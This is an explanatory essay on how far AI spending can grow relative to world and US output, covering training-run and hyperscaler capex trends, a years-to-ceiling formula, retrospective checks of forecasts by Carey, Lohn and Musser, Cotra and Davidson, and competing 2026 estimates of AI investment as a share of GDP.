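# Limits on AI spending as a share of world output, and the slowdown they would force

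## Why AI spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely

AI companies train their most capable systems, called frontier models, by running very large calculations on specialised chips. The largest of these calculations have grown four to five times a year since about 2010, and most of the recent growth came from higher spending. World output, in current prices, grows by about 5 percent a year. If both trends continue, AI spending will take up a growing share of world output, which cannot go on indefinitely.

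The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by roughly 70 percent a year since 2023. If AI investment grew at that rate from 0.9 percent of world output in 2026, it would equal all world output in just under ten years. Long before then, either AI spending would have to slow to the economy's growth rate or the economy would have to grow as fast as AI spending. Forecasters who expect the slowdown usually pick a spending ceiling, the highest share of GDP they think a given kind of AI spending can reach. Convergence is the point after which AI spending grows no faster than the economy.

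Putting a date on convergence takes a present share, a growth rate and a ceiling. All of them depend on which spending one counts.

### Four kinds of spending

The "cost" of AI can mean the cost of a single training run, the machine it runs on, a company's yearly research budget, or the investment of a whole industry. These sums now range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and they grow at different rates.

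Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of this compute for 41 models published between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They counted the electricity each run used and the value its chips lost during the run. Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive, so the researchers assumed that price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

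On that basis, the cost of a frontier run rose 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, had an estimated cost of $40 million. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the cost of each but gave nearly the same growth, 2.5 times a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to estimate, raised the growth rate to about 3 times a year.

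That series ends in 2023, and newer estimates differ. The research institute Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's own model database to track the most expensive training run to date, and finds that its cost rose only tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 2 times a year. Tracking only the most expensive run can give a different rate from fitting a trend to many models, and little data on closed frontier models has been available since early 2025. A growth rate anywhere from 2 to 3.5 times a year seems defensible for the period since GPT-4.

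A training run uses its hardware for only a few months, but someone has to buy all of that hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the cost of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, and found that their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and early 2025, after inflation. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. If the trend continues, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the current upfront cost of a complete site at $38 billion for a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output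 of a nuclear reactor.

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the cost of machines has grown more slowly than the cost of runs. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so each uses up more of its machine's life, and research staff have become more expensive. Staff costs cannot explain the 2.4 figure, which counts only hardware and energy. But longer runs are enough by themselves, since 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7, well within the interval that Cottier and colleagues reported.

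A company's **R&D compute** is all the computing it uses to develop models, including experiments and final training runs, but not the computing that serves its customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 23 percent of it at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

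A company can therefore change the size of its biggest training run without changing its budget much, or the other way round. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Recent growth figures for company budgets combine the compute used for research with the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that this combined spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

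**Industry-wide capital expenditure.** Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Most of the industry's capex comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Sources define this group differently; Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* defines it as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capex has grown about 70 percent a year since GPT-4 and came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. On that trend it would reach $770 billion in 2026, and first-quarter capex was $156.1 billion, almost exactly the $155.1 billion projected, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These totals include the five companies' capex unrelated to AI.

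### How money turns into computing power

The amount of compute that a buyer gets is the money spent multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. It improved by 49 percent a year in constant dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, and by 45 percent in current dollars. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as the chip designer Nvidia's new Blackwell generation took over the market. The older estimate of 1.4 times a year falls within the interval and remains a fair round number.

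Growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance should equal growth in computing power, and these figures roughly fit. Training costs growing 3.5 times a year and price-performance growing 1.49 times imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 times a year that Epoch AI has measured for frontier models since 2020. For the industry, capex growth of 1.7 times a year implies that computing power grows 2.5 times a year, which is also the growth rate for the computing power of newly sold chips since 2024. This match is only rough evidence, because capex includes buildings and land, the price-performance series covers only chips, and the periods differ, but the calculation doesn't seem to leave out anything large.

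Growth factors multiply, so each factor's share of total growth is calculated using logarithms. By this measure, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute for the largest runs and somewhat more than half of the growth in compute that the whole industry buys. If spending grew only as fast as nominal GDP, at 5 percent a year, both growth rates would fall to about 1.5 times a year, and nearly all of the remaining growth would come from better chips.

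Pilz and colleagues divide the same growth by physical cause. Training compute grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, which they match with a 3.0-fold yearly rise in the performance of the largest company-owned systems and a 1.4-fold yearly rise in the length of runs. Among leading systems of all owners, performance grew 2.5 times a year, about equally from using more chips and from using better ones. Longer runs and better chips add to spending, just as more chips do. A longer run costs more because it ties up the hardware for longer. Nvidia's GB300 sells for about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100 in constant dollars, for some 200 times the performance. Run length also has a limit, since on trend the largest run in 2030 would take 16 months.

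An AI model's capability depends on its algorithms as well as on the compute used to train it. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, as researchers find better designs and training methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so it can keep growing when the hardware budget does not. That gain is hard to separate from other factors. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, but this is the price of running a model, and the fall reflects cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

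AI capability is often measured by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The capability doubling time is how long a measure like this takes to double. A spending limit would slow growth in compute, which should lengthen the doubling time by an amount that depends on algorithmic progress.

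### Years to a ceiling

Let *s* be AI spending's present share of output and *c* the ceiling. Let spending grow by a factor *g* each year and GDP by a factor *y*, so that 50 percent growth means *g* = 1.5. After one year the share is *s* × *g*/*y*, and after *T* years it is *s* × (*g*/*y*)^*T*. Setting this equal to *c* and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(c/s) / [ln(g) − ln(y)]

The numerator measures the proportional increase needed for the share to reach the ceiling, and the denominator measures how quickly the share grows. If spending grows no faster than GDP, the share never reaches the ceiling and the formula doesn't apply.

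If global AI investment starts at 0.9 percent of world output and the ceiling is 5 percent, the share can rise 5.56-fold before it reaches the limit. The starting figure is in line with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which put total AI capex in 2026 at close to $1 trillion on an annualised basis, almost 1 percent of gross world product. The time to reach the ceiling is ln(5.56), or 1.715, divided by the gap between the log growth rates of AI spending and nominal GDP. If GDP grows 5 percent a year and spending grows 50 percent, that gap is ln(1.5) − ln(1.05) = 0.357, and the share reaches the ceiling in 4.8 years. If spending doubles each year, the gap is 0.644 and the share reaches the ceiling in 2.7 years.

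The same calculation for other ceilings gives:

| Ceiling (share of world output) | Spending grows 50% a year | 70% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 4.8 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 6.8 years | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |

The height of the ceiling has little effect on the date when spending would reach it. The ceiling rises fivefold between the top and bottom rows, which would cover most disagreements about how much the world could bear to spend on AI. At 70 percent growth, this moves the date by a little over three years. In general, multiplying the ceiling by *k* adds ln(*k*) / [ln(*g*) − ln(*y*)] years, whatever the starting share. For a cost that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, like that of the training runs in the study by Cottier and colleagues, tripling the ceiling adds 1.3 years. Errors in the present share also have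 little effect. If true spending is half the estimate, the date moves as far as it would if the ceiling were doubled.

The growth rate of spending matters much more. If AI spending grew 20 percent a year instead of 50, it would take almost 13 years to rise from 0.9 to 5 percent of world output. A modest increase in economic growth would make less difference. If world output grew 10 percent a year instead of 5, AI spending growing at 50 percent would still reach 5 percent of it after 5.5 years. Output would have to grow almost as fast as AI spending to remove the limit.

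How close AI spending is to the limit also depends on which spending is counted. Total chip purchases are already near 1 percent of world output, which is roughly $110 trillion. A single training run costing $500 million is less than a thousandth of one percent, and if that cost grew 2.4 times a year, it would take about nine years to reach 1 percent. But the run has to take place on chips that somebody has bought, so its cost alone makes the limit look further away than it is. The largest runs can outgrow the industry's capital spending only by using a growing fraction of its chips.

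The leading AI companies can expand their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that start at 20 percent and expand their compute a third faster than the world total would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry's capex would have to more than double annually, which matches the scenario in the right-hand column of the table or is worse.

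### A gradual bend or a sudden stop

The formula assumes that spending grows at full speed until it hits the ceiling, when its growth rate drops at once to that of GDP. Real spending could slow down earlier. Suppose it grows 70 percent in the first year, then 50, 35 and 20 percent, and after that keeps pace with the economy. Its share of world output would rise from 0.9 percent to about 3.1 percent after four years and then level off. Spending growth would fall to the rate of GDP growth at about the same time as if spending had grown 70 percent a year until it hit a 5 percent ceiling, but less would be spent along the way and the slowdown would be visible from the second year.

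Company accounts give some reason to expect growth in AI spending to slow. The five hyperscalers' cash capex has been growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, has been growing 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that on these trends capex would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the group as a whole. Oracle's capex had already caught up by then, while Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028, so the companies need not all slow down at the same time.

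A company that has used up its own cash depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds within months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes frontier companies planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. If investors decided that the returns would not come, AI spending could stop growing well before it reached any limit set by the wider economy.

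Even if AI spending suddenly stopped growing, growth in computing power would slow only gradually, because chips bought in earlier years keep working. If yearly purchases of compute had been growing 2.5 times a year and spending growth then fell overnight to 5 percent, purchases would grow only about 1.5 times a year. If no old chips were retired, the installed stock would still grow 1.9 times in the first year after the break, 1.7 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third. Epoch AI likewise does not expect a slowdown around 2029 to be a "wall", because flat capex would keep adding to the stock for years, chips would still improve, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

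## Forecasts from 2018 to 2024 that set a ceiling on spending

The earliest of these forecasts dealt with the cost of a single training run and started from a much steeper trend in training compute than today's. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gathered estimates for well-known AI results and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program.

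OpenAI thought the absolute limits on spending were far away, because the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy and the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, and the compute used in the largest runs had grown by more than that in the previous six years. If that trend had continued, spending would have reached the limit within another six years, and cheaper chips would have delayed this by only a year or two.

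Two months later, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth would be affordable. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the historical period used, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to sustain the growth.

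Carey set a ceiling by looking at the most famous crash programmes of the US government, the richest possible buyer. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over three years, nearly 1 percent of US GDP in 1945. NASA's budget peaked during the Apollo programme at about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. One percent of US GDP in 2018 was about $200 billion, and spending that followed the trend from $10 million would reach that level in 5 to 6 years. For private companies, Carey used a ceiling of $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. Spending would reach that level in 3.5 to 4.5 years.

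So companies would have had to fall behind the trend by early 2023 and the government by mid-2024. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would have extended the trend by another three or four years. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware. By Carey's estimates, no company could have afforded that.

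The trend ended much sooner, well before anyone reached either ceiling. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) added newer large experiments to OpenAI's chart and argued that the trend had stopped around the time OpenAI published it. Carey's arithmetic was sound and the starting cost was reasonable, but the growth rate did not hold.

### Pricing the old trend to 2026

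Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the same trend a price for each month. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each about 10^20 operations, and used the rental price of Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a model trained on about a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of over $450 million. After that the bill would pass a series of landmarks:

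- the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022
- the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023
- a year of the Apollo programme, which they put at $450 billion in today's economy, in October 2024
- the whole of US GDP in June 2026

Cheaper computing hardly changed these dates. The cost of the largest model would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

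Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo looks too high. They put the programme's yearly cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, but the figures Carey cites for all of NASA in its peak year, $4.5 billion out of a GDP of $815 billion, give 0.55 percent. The mistake matters little here, because the trend would reach a ceiling a quarter as high only two doublings, or seven months, sooner.

They also checked whether enough chips existed. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. Even so, by December 2025 the trend would have required a single model to occupy all of these chips for three years. If the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, that point would come only a year later.

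Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't broken already. They were right, and their own evidence suggested that it had already broken. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, compared with the 20,000 implied by the trend. It used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although the trend projected a several-hundredfold increase between the two. The trend would have put the cost of the largest training run above US GDP by July 2026. Poleg found that the most expensive run by then had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about fifty thousand times less than the trend implied.

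Lohn and Musser's advice has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute, and told US policymakers to attract talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. But compute still grew very fast after tenfold yearly growth ended, and companies kept raising their budgets to pay for it. Lohn and Musser expected a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 to cost about $200 million. GPT-4 cost perhaps $80 million at the cloud prices they used, and companies could soon afford twice that much.

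### Cotra's cap of 1 percent of GDP

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a spending limit into a much larger forecast in 2020. The "biological anchors" report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute this would take, then projected how much the richest developer could buy each year.

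That second projection starts with the most expensive training run of 2025, which Cotra expected to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years at first. Growth slows as spending approaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, and spending then grows with that economy, at about 3 percent a year. Like Carey, Cotra used the Manhattan and Apollo projects as guides for setting the cap.

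Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would have 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In the forecast, compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year, and spending at first doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. Together these make affordable compute grow 87% a year. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only 3% a year, so growth in affordable compute falls to 36% a year and its doubling time rises from 1.1 years to 2.3.

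If spending doubled every two years, it would reach the cap in about 2042, given US GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3 percent a year. Cotra also assumed that a dollar would never buy more than 10^24 FLOP, a limit that chips improving at the assumed rate would reach around 2078. From then on, affordable compute could grow only as fast as the economy.

Some readers thought the cap was too low, because the companies that train AI sell to the whole world and have no reason to stop at a fraction of one country's GDP. Basing the cap on world output would add two or three doublings, or four to six years at Cotra's rate. Other readers thought the cap was too high, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo were national efforts, and for a single company to spend as much, wealth would have to be far more concentrated than it is now. Both objections seem fair, but neither moves the date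 by much more than a reasonable change in the growth rate would.

In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040 and raised the probability of its arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The most important reason was that transformative AI might require automating only most of AI research, not science as a whole. Cotra also thought that profits from earlier AI products might raise research spending faster than the original trend lines, but became a little less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025.

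Cotra had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this raised affordable compute in every year by the same factor, as much as about 3.6 years of growth would before spending reaches the cap, or 7.3 years afterward. None of the changes that shortened the forecast raised the cap itself.

The expected slowdown still shaped the new forecast. Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050, so the chance of it arriving in any one year fell from almost 4 percentage points in the late 2030s to 1 point in the 2040s. When a reader questioned the steep drop, Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last if it didn't lead to transformative AI. By the 2040s or 2050s, Cotra argued, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard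 to increase that amount quickly.

### Checking Cotra and Davidson against 2026

Cotra's forecast of spending through 2025 was too high but grew at about the right rate. It rose from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, somewhat more than doubling every year. Lohn and Musser considered $4.6 million a realistic cost for GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. Those two figures imply that costs grew about 2.6-fold a year, starting from about a quarter of Cotra's initial figure. The two estimates used different methods, and Cotra was also trying to count runs that companies never announced, so the forecast may have been closer to actual spending than this comparison suggests.

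Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, which is growth of 1.4 times a year. That rate now looks too low, since the cost of frontier runs has grown 2 to 3.5 times a year since GPT-4. One or two years of data can't show how spending will grow until the 2040s, but the slowdown that Cotra expected from 2025 has not appeared so far.

A group of professional forecasters with strong track records expected much less spending and did worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which GPT-4 exceeded almost two years early. Their later forecasts implied that spending would take more than eight years to double. Replacing Cotra's assumptions about chips, spending and algorithms with theirs would have moved the median date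 for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, makes spending respond to what AI can do. The share of world output spent on compute rises at one rate until AI can automate enough work for investors and governments to take notice, then faster until it reaches an assumed maximum. Davidson chose these rates by judgement and called it a significant weakness that they were not derived from the profits companies could expect. The model also lets AI speed up AI research, and its median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's original median.

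*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concluded that Cotra and Davidson were both nearly right about willingness to spend and the price of compute. This seems right for spending up to 2025. The retrospective also credits them with more or less predicting the boom in data-centre construction, but Cotra's forecast covered only the cost of one training run.

The larger error was in algorithmic progress. According to the retrospective, which draws on a report card John Crox compiled in 2025, Cotra assumed a gain of about 30 percent a year, while the measured gain was 200 percent, a tripling each year. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, then assumed even slower progress because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured trends into Davidson's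 model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Crox kept a financial limit too, and slowed the growth of compute from 2025 because continuing at the old rate past about 2030 would require a single company to spend close to $1 trillion.

This error changes how much a spending cap would matter. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, hitting Cotra's cap would lower the growth of effective compute from 2.4 to 1.8 times a year, a cut of about 36 percent in the logarithmic growth rate. If they improve threefold a year, growth would fall from 5.6 to 4.1 times a year, a cut of only 18 percent. The second calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, the cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

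### A predicted slowdown after GPT-5

In 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a 33 percent chance that growth in the number of chips used for the largest training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The contributor expected the limit to come from electricity and construction time rather than a share of GDP. GPT-4 had used perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 chips drawing 15 to 25 megawatts, and the largest known data centre at the time drew about 150 megawatts. If GPT-5 used ten times as many chips as GPT-4, it would need about 250 megawatts. A further tenfold increase would require 2.5 gigawatts, more than two nuclear reactors produce.

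The post assumed that building such a site might take four years. A tenfold increase over four years is 1.8-fold growth a year. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 1.7-fold, effective compute would grow fourfold a year. If investment instead grew 2.8-fold a year, as was typical before ChatGPT, effective compute would grow 6.2-fold a year.

The author later added a note saying the claim was probably wrong. Readers had pointed out that a company can train one model across several data centres, as Google had done with its Gemini model. Single sites also grew faster than expected. By March 2025 Colossus already had about as many chips as the post had assumed for GPT-5.

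The assumption about GPT-5 was also wrong. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI was spending far more on R&D compute. This suggests that the company chose to use its chips for other research, and that electricity did not limit GPT-5's size. Some kind of slowdown may still have happened, judging by Poleg's figures for the most expensive run, but Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no break.

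### How far the largest runs are from each ceiling

No one has come close to any of the spending ceilings in these forecasts. The table compares them with $500 million, roughly the cost of the most expensive training run as of mid-2026. The last column shows when a run would reach each ceiling if costs grew by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

| Ceiling for a single run | Amount | Original date | Gap in 2026 | Date at recent growth rates |
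|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson search (Lohn and Musser) | $13 billion | May 2023 | 27 times | 2029–2031 |
| Large company's R&D budget (Carey) | $20 billion | 2022–2023 | 40 times | 2029–2031 |
| 1% of US GDP in 2018 (Carey) | $200 billion | 2023–2024 | 400 times | 2031–2035 |
| 1% of US GDP, rising with the economy (Cotra) | about $300 billion in 2026 | about 2042 | 600 times | 2031–2036 |

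Lohn and Musser, like Carey, used a growth rate that was far too high, so the largest training run was still far below these ceilings when their trend would have reached them. Cotra set the starting cost too high, which alone would put the real date after 2042, but spending has grown so much faster than Cotra assumed that it could reach the cap six to eleven years earlier.

Total AI capex already equals about 3 percent of US GDP. This shows that investors will put more than 1 percent of the largest economy's output into AI as a whole, so the comparison with Apollo looks less extravagant than it did in 2020. The figure doesn't test Cotra's cap, because the money pays for many training runs, for experiments and for serving customers.

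The cap of 1 percent of US GDP may be too high for a single run, though. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. If that share held, a developer that spent 1 percent of US GDP on a final run would spend 10 percent, or about $3 trillion a year at today's prices, on all its R&D compute. Developers could avoid this by putting much more of their budget into one final run. If they don't, and 1 percent of GDP is instead the most that a developer can spend on all its R&D compute, the ceiling for one run is a tenth as high and the last date in the table comes about two to three and a half years earlier.

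## The 2026 data-centre boom as a share of GDP

Total AI investment is nearly 1 percent of world output, much closer to historical limits than the cost of any single training run. More than half of that investment takes place in the United States. Published figures for the United States range from 0.8 percent of GDP in early 2026 to about 3 percent in 2027, but much of the gap arises because they cover different kinds of spending in different places.

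### How Goldman Sachs arrived at $1 trillion

The most common measure of AI investment is the capex of the American hyperscalers, which analysts in August 2026 expected to reach $794 billion for the year. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) lists several problems with this number. It leaves out private companies and companies outside the US, it includes capex that has nothing to do with AI, and some of the money pays for data centres abroad. The bank's economists corrected for these problems in four steps:

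1. They added the expected capex of other American companies exposed to AI, of important private AI companies (using media reports) and of AI-exposed companies in other countries.
2. They subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, because the bank's equity analysts think nearly all the capex added since then has gone to AI. They treated foreign and less exposed companies the same way, but counted all the capex of the private AI companies.
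3. They removed financial leases where they could, since another company may already have counted the leased hardware as its own capex.
4. They used the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the investment takes place in the US, and assumed that the major Chinese and Korean companies invest elsewhere.

The resulting estimate of AI investment was $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9 percent of world output, and $581 billion in the US, or 1.8 percent of US GDP. The hyperscaler total therefore understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount.

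The second step looks weakest, because it assumes that ordinary capex has stayed at its 2022 level. If Amazon has expanded its warehouses since then, the method counts the extra cost as AI investment. This could matter, since Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). But Goldman Sachs also tried two other methods. One compared the profits of companies that supply the buildout with what analysts had projected in 2022. The other used official investment data for the US and trade data for other countries. Both gave about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US.

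AI investment as a share of American GDP depends heavily on the fourth step, which estimates how much of the spending takes place in the US. Goldman Sachs puts the US portion at 58 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the US has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. Epoch AI assumes 70 percent for networking equipment, in line with where the hyperscalers spend. Applied to the same $1 trillion, these percentages would put American AI investment at 1.5 to 2.2 percent of GDP.

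Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.5 percent of US GDP and 1.3 percent of world output in 2027, then 2.8 and 1.4 percent in 2028. If world output grows 5 percent a year, the forecast implies that AI investment will grow about 50 percent in 2027 but only about 13 percent in 2028. That would bring growth in AI spending close to growth in world output within two years. But the bank extrapolated the forecast from analysts' estimates for individual companies, and its own strategists think the 2027 estimates are probably too low.

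### Why other estimates are higher or lower

Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, divides hyperscaler capex by US GDP in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. The ratio is 0.6 percent in 2023, 1.4 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2027, after which analysts expect it to stay at roughly 3 percent through 2029. Because the capex is worldwide, the ratio is higher than the share of the US economy that goes to AI. The $794 billion expected for 2026 would be 2.5 percent of US GDP on this measure, compared with Goldman Sachs's 1.8 percent.

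Epoch AI starts from official US statistics and adds up spending on computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment. For computers, it extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above that trend to AI. The construction figures come from the Census Bureau. For networking equipment, Epoch AI made its own estimate from company accounts and market research, because the official category also includes ordinary telecoms equipment. The total came to about 0.8 percent of US GDP in early 2026.

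Much of the gap between 0.8 and 1.8 percent comes from timing. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and over $210 billion in the third. If all American AI investment rose at that pace, Epoch AI's figure would have reached nearly 1.3 percent by the third quarter and would average about 1.1 percent over the year.

A later estimate from the national accounts supports this. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) estimates that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter. This includes equipment unrelated to AI, but the same categories averaged a stable 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. The 1.2-point excess is almost what Epoch AI's figure would imply.

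A gap of about 0.7 percent of GDP, or $230 billion, still remains between the two national-accounts estimates and Goldman Sachs's. Part of it is probably due to scope, since company capex also includes land, power equipment and factories. Official statistics may also miss some AI investment. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy point out that statisticians may wrongly classify some AI servers as inputs that a business uses up instead of as long-lived capital. It is hard to tell how much each explains, and the true American share for 2026 could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.8 percent.

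*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), put American investment in data centres and chip factories at 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, with about half going to data centres and their equipment. Outside forecasts of demand suggested that data centres' share of GDP would rise from 0.5 percent to between 0.8 and 1.3 percent within five years. If Klein's excess of 1.2 points is mostly data centres, the share rose most of the way to the top of that range in little more than a year.

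| What the estimate counts | Divided by | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | World output | 2026 | 0.9% |
| AI investment in the US (Goldman Sachs) | US GDP | 2026 | 1.8% |
| All hyperscaler capex, worldwide (Slok) | US GDP | 2027 | 3.1% |
| Above-trend computers, data-centre construction and networking in the US (Epoch AI) | US GDP | Early 2026 | about 0.8% |
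| All computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells in the US (Klein) | US GDP | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Data centres and chip factories in the US (Aldasoro and colleagues) | US GDP | Mid-2025 | 1% |

None of these estimates subtracts imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server from Mexico, investment and imports rise by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 points in the third. The 1.8 percent therefore measures investment spending in the US, a good part of which pays for work done in other countries.

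Imports also affect where a ceiling might lie. The US can raise its AI investment without moving its own workers into making servers, as long as factories in Asia and Mexico can supply them, but the world as a whole cannot import servers. The share of world output is therefore a better guide than the share of US GDP to how much further spending can rise, although the US share is better for comparing the boom with earlier American ones.

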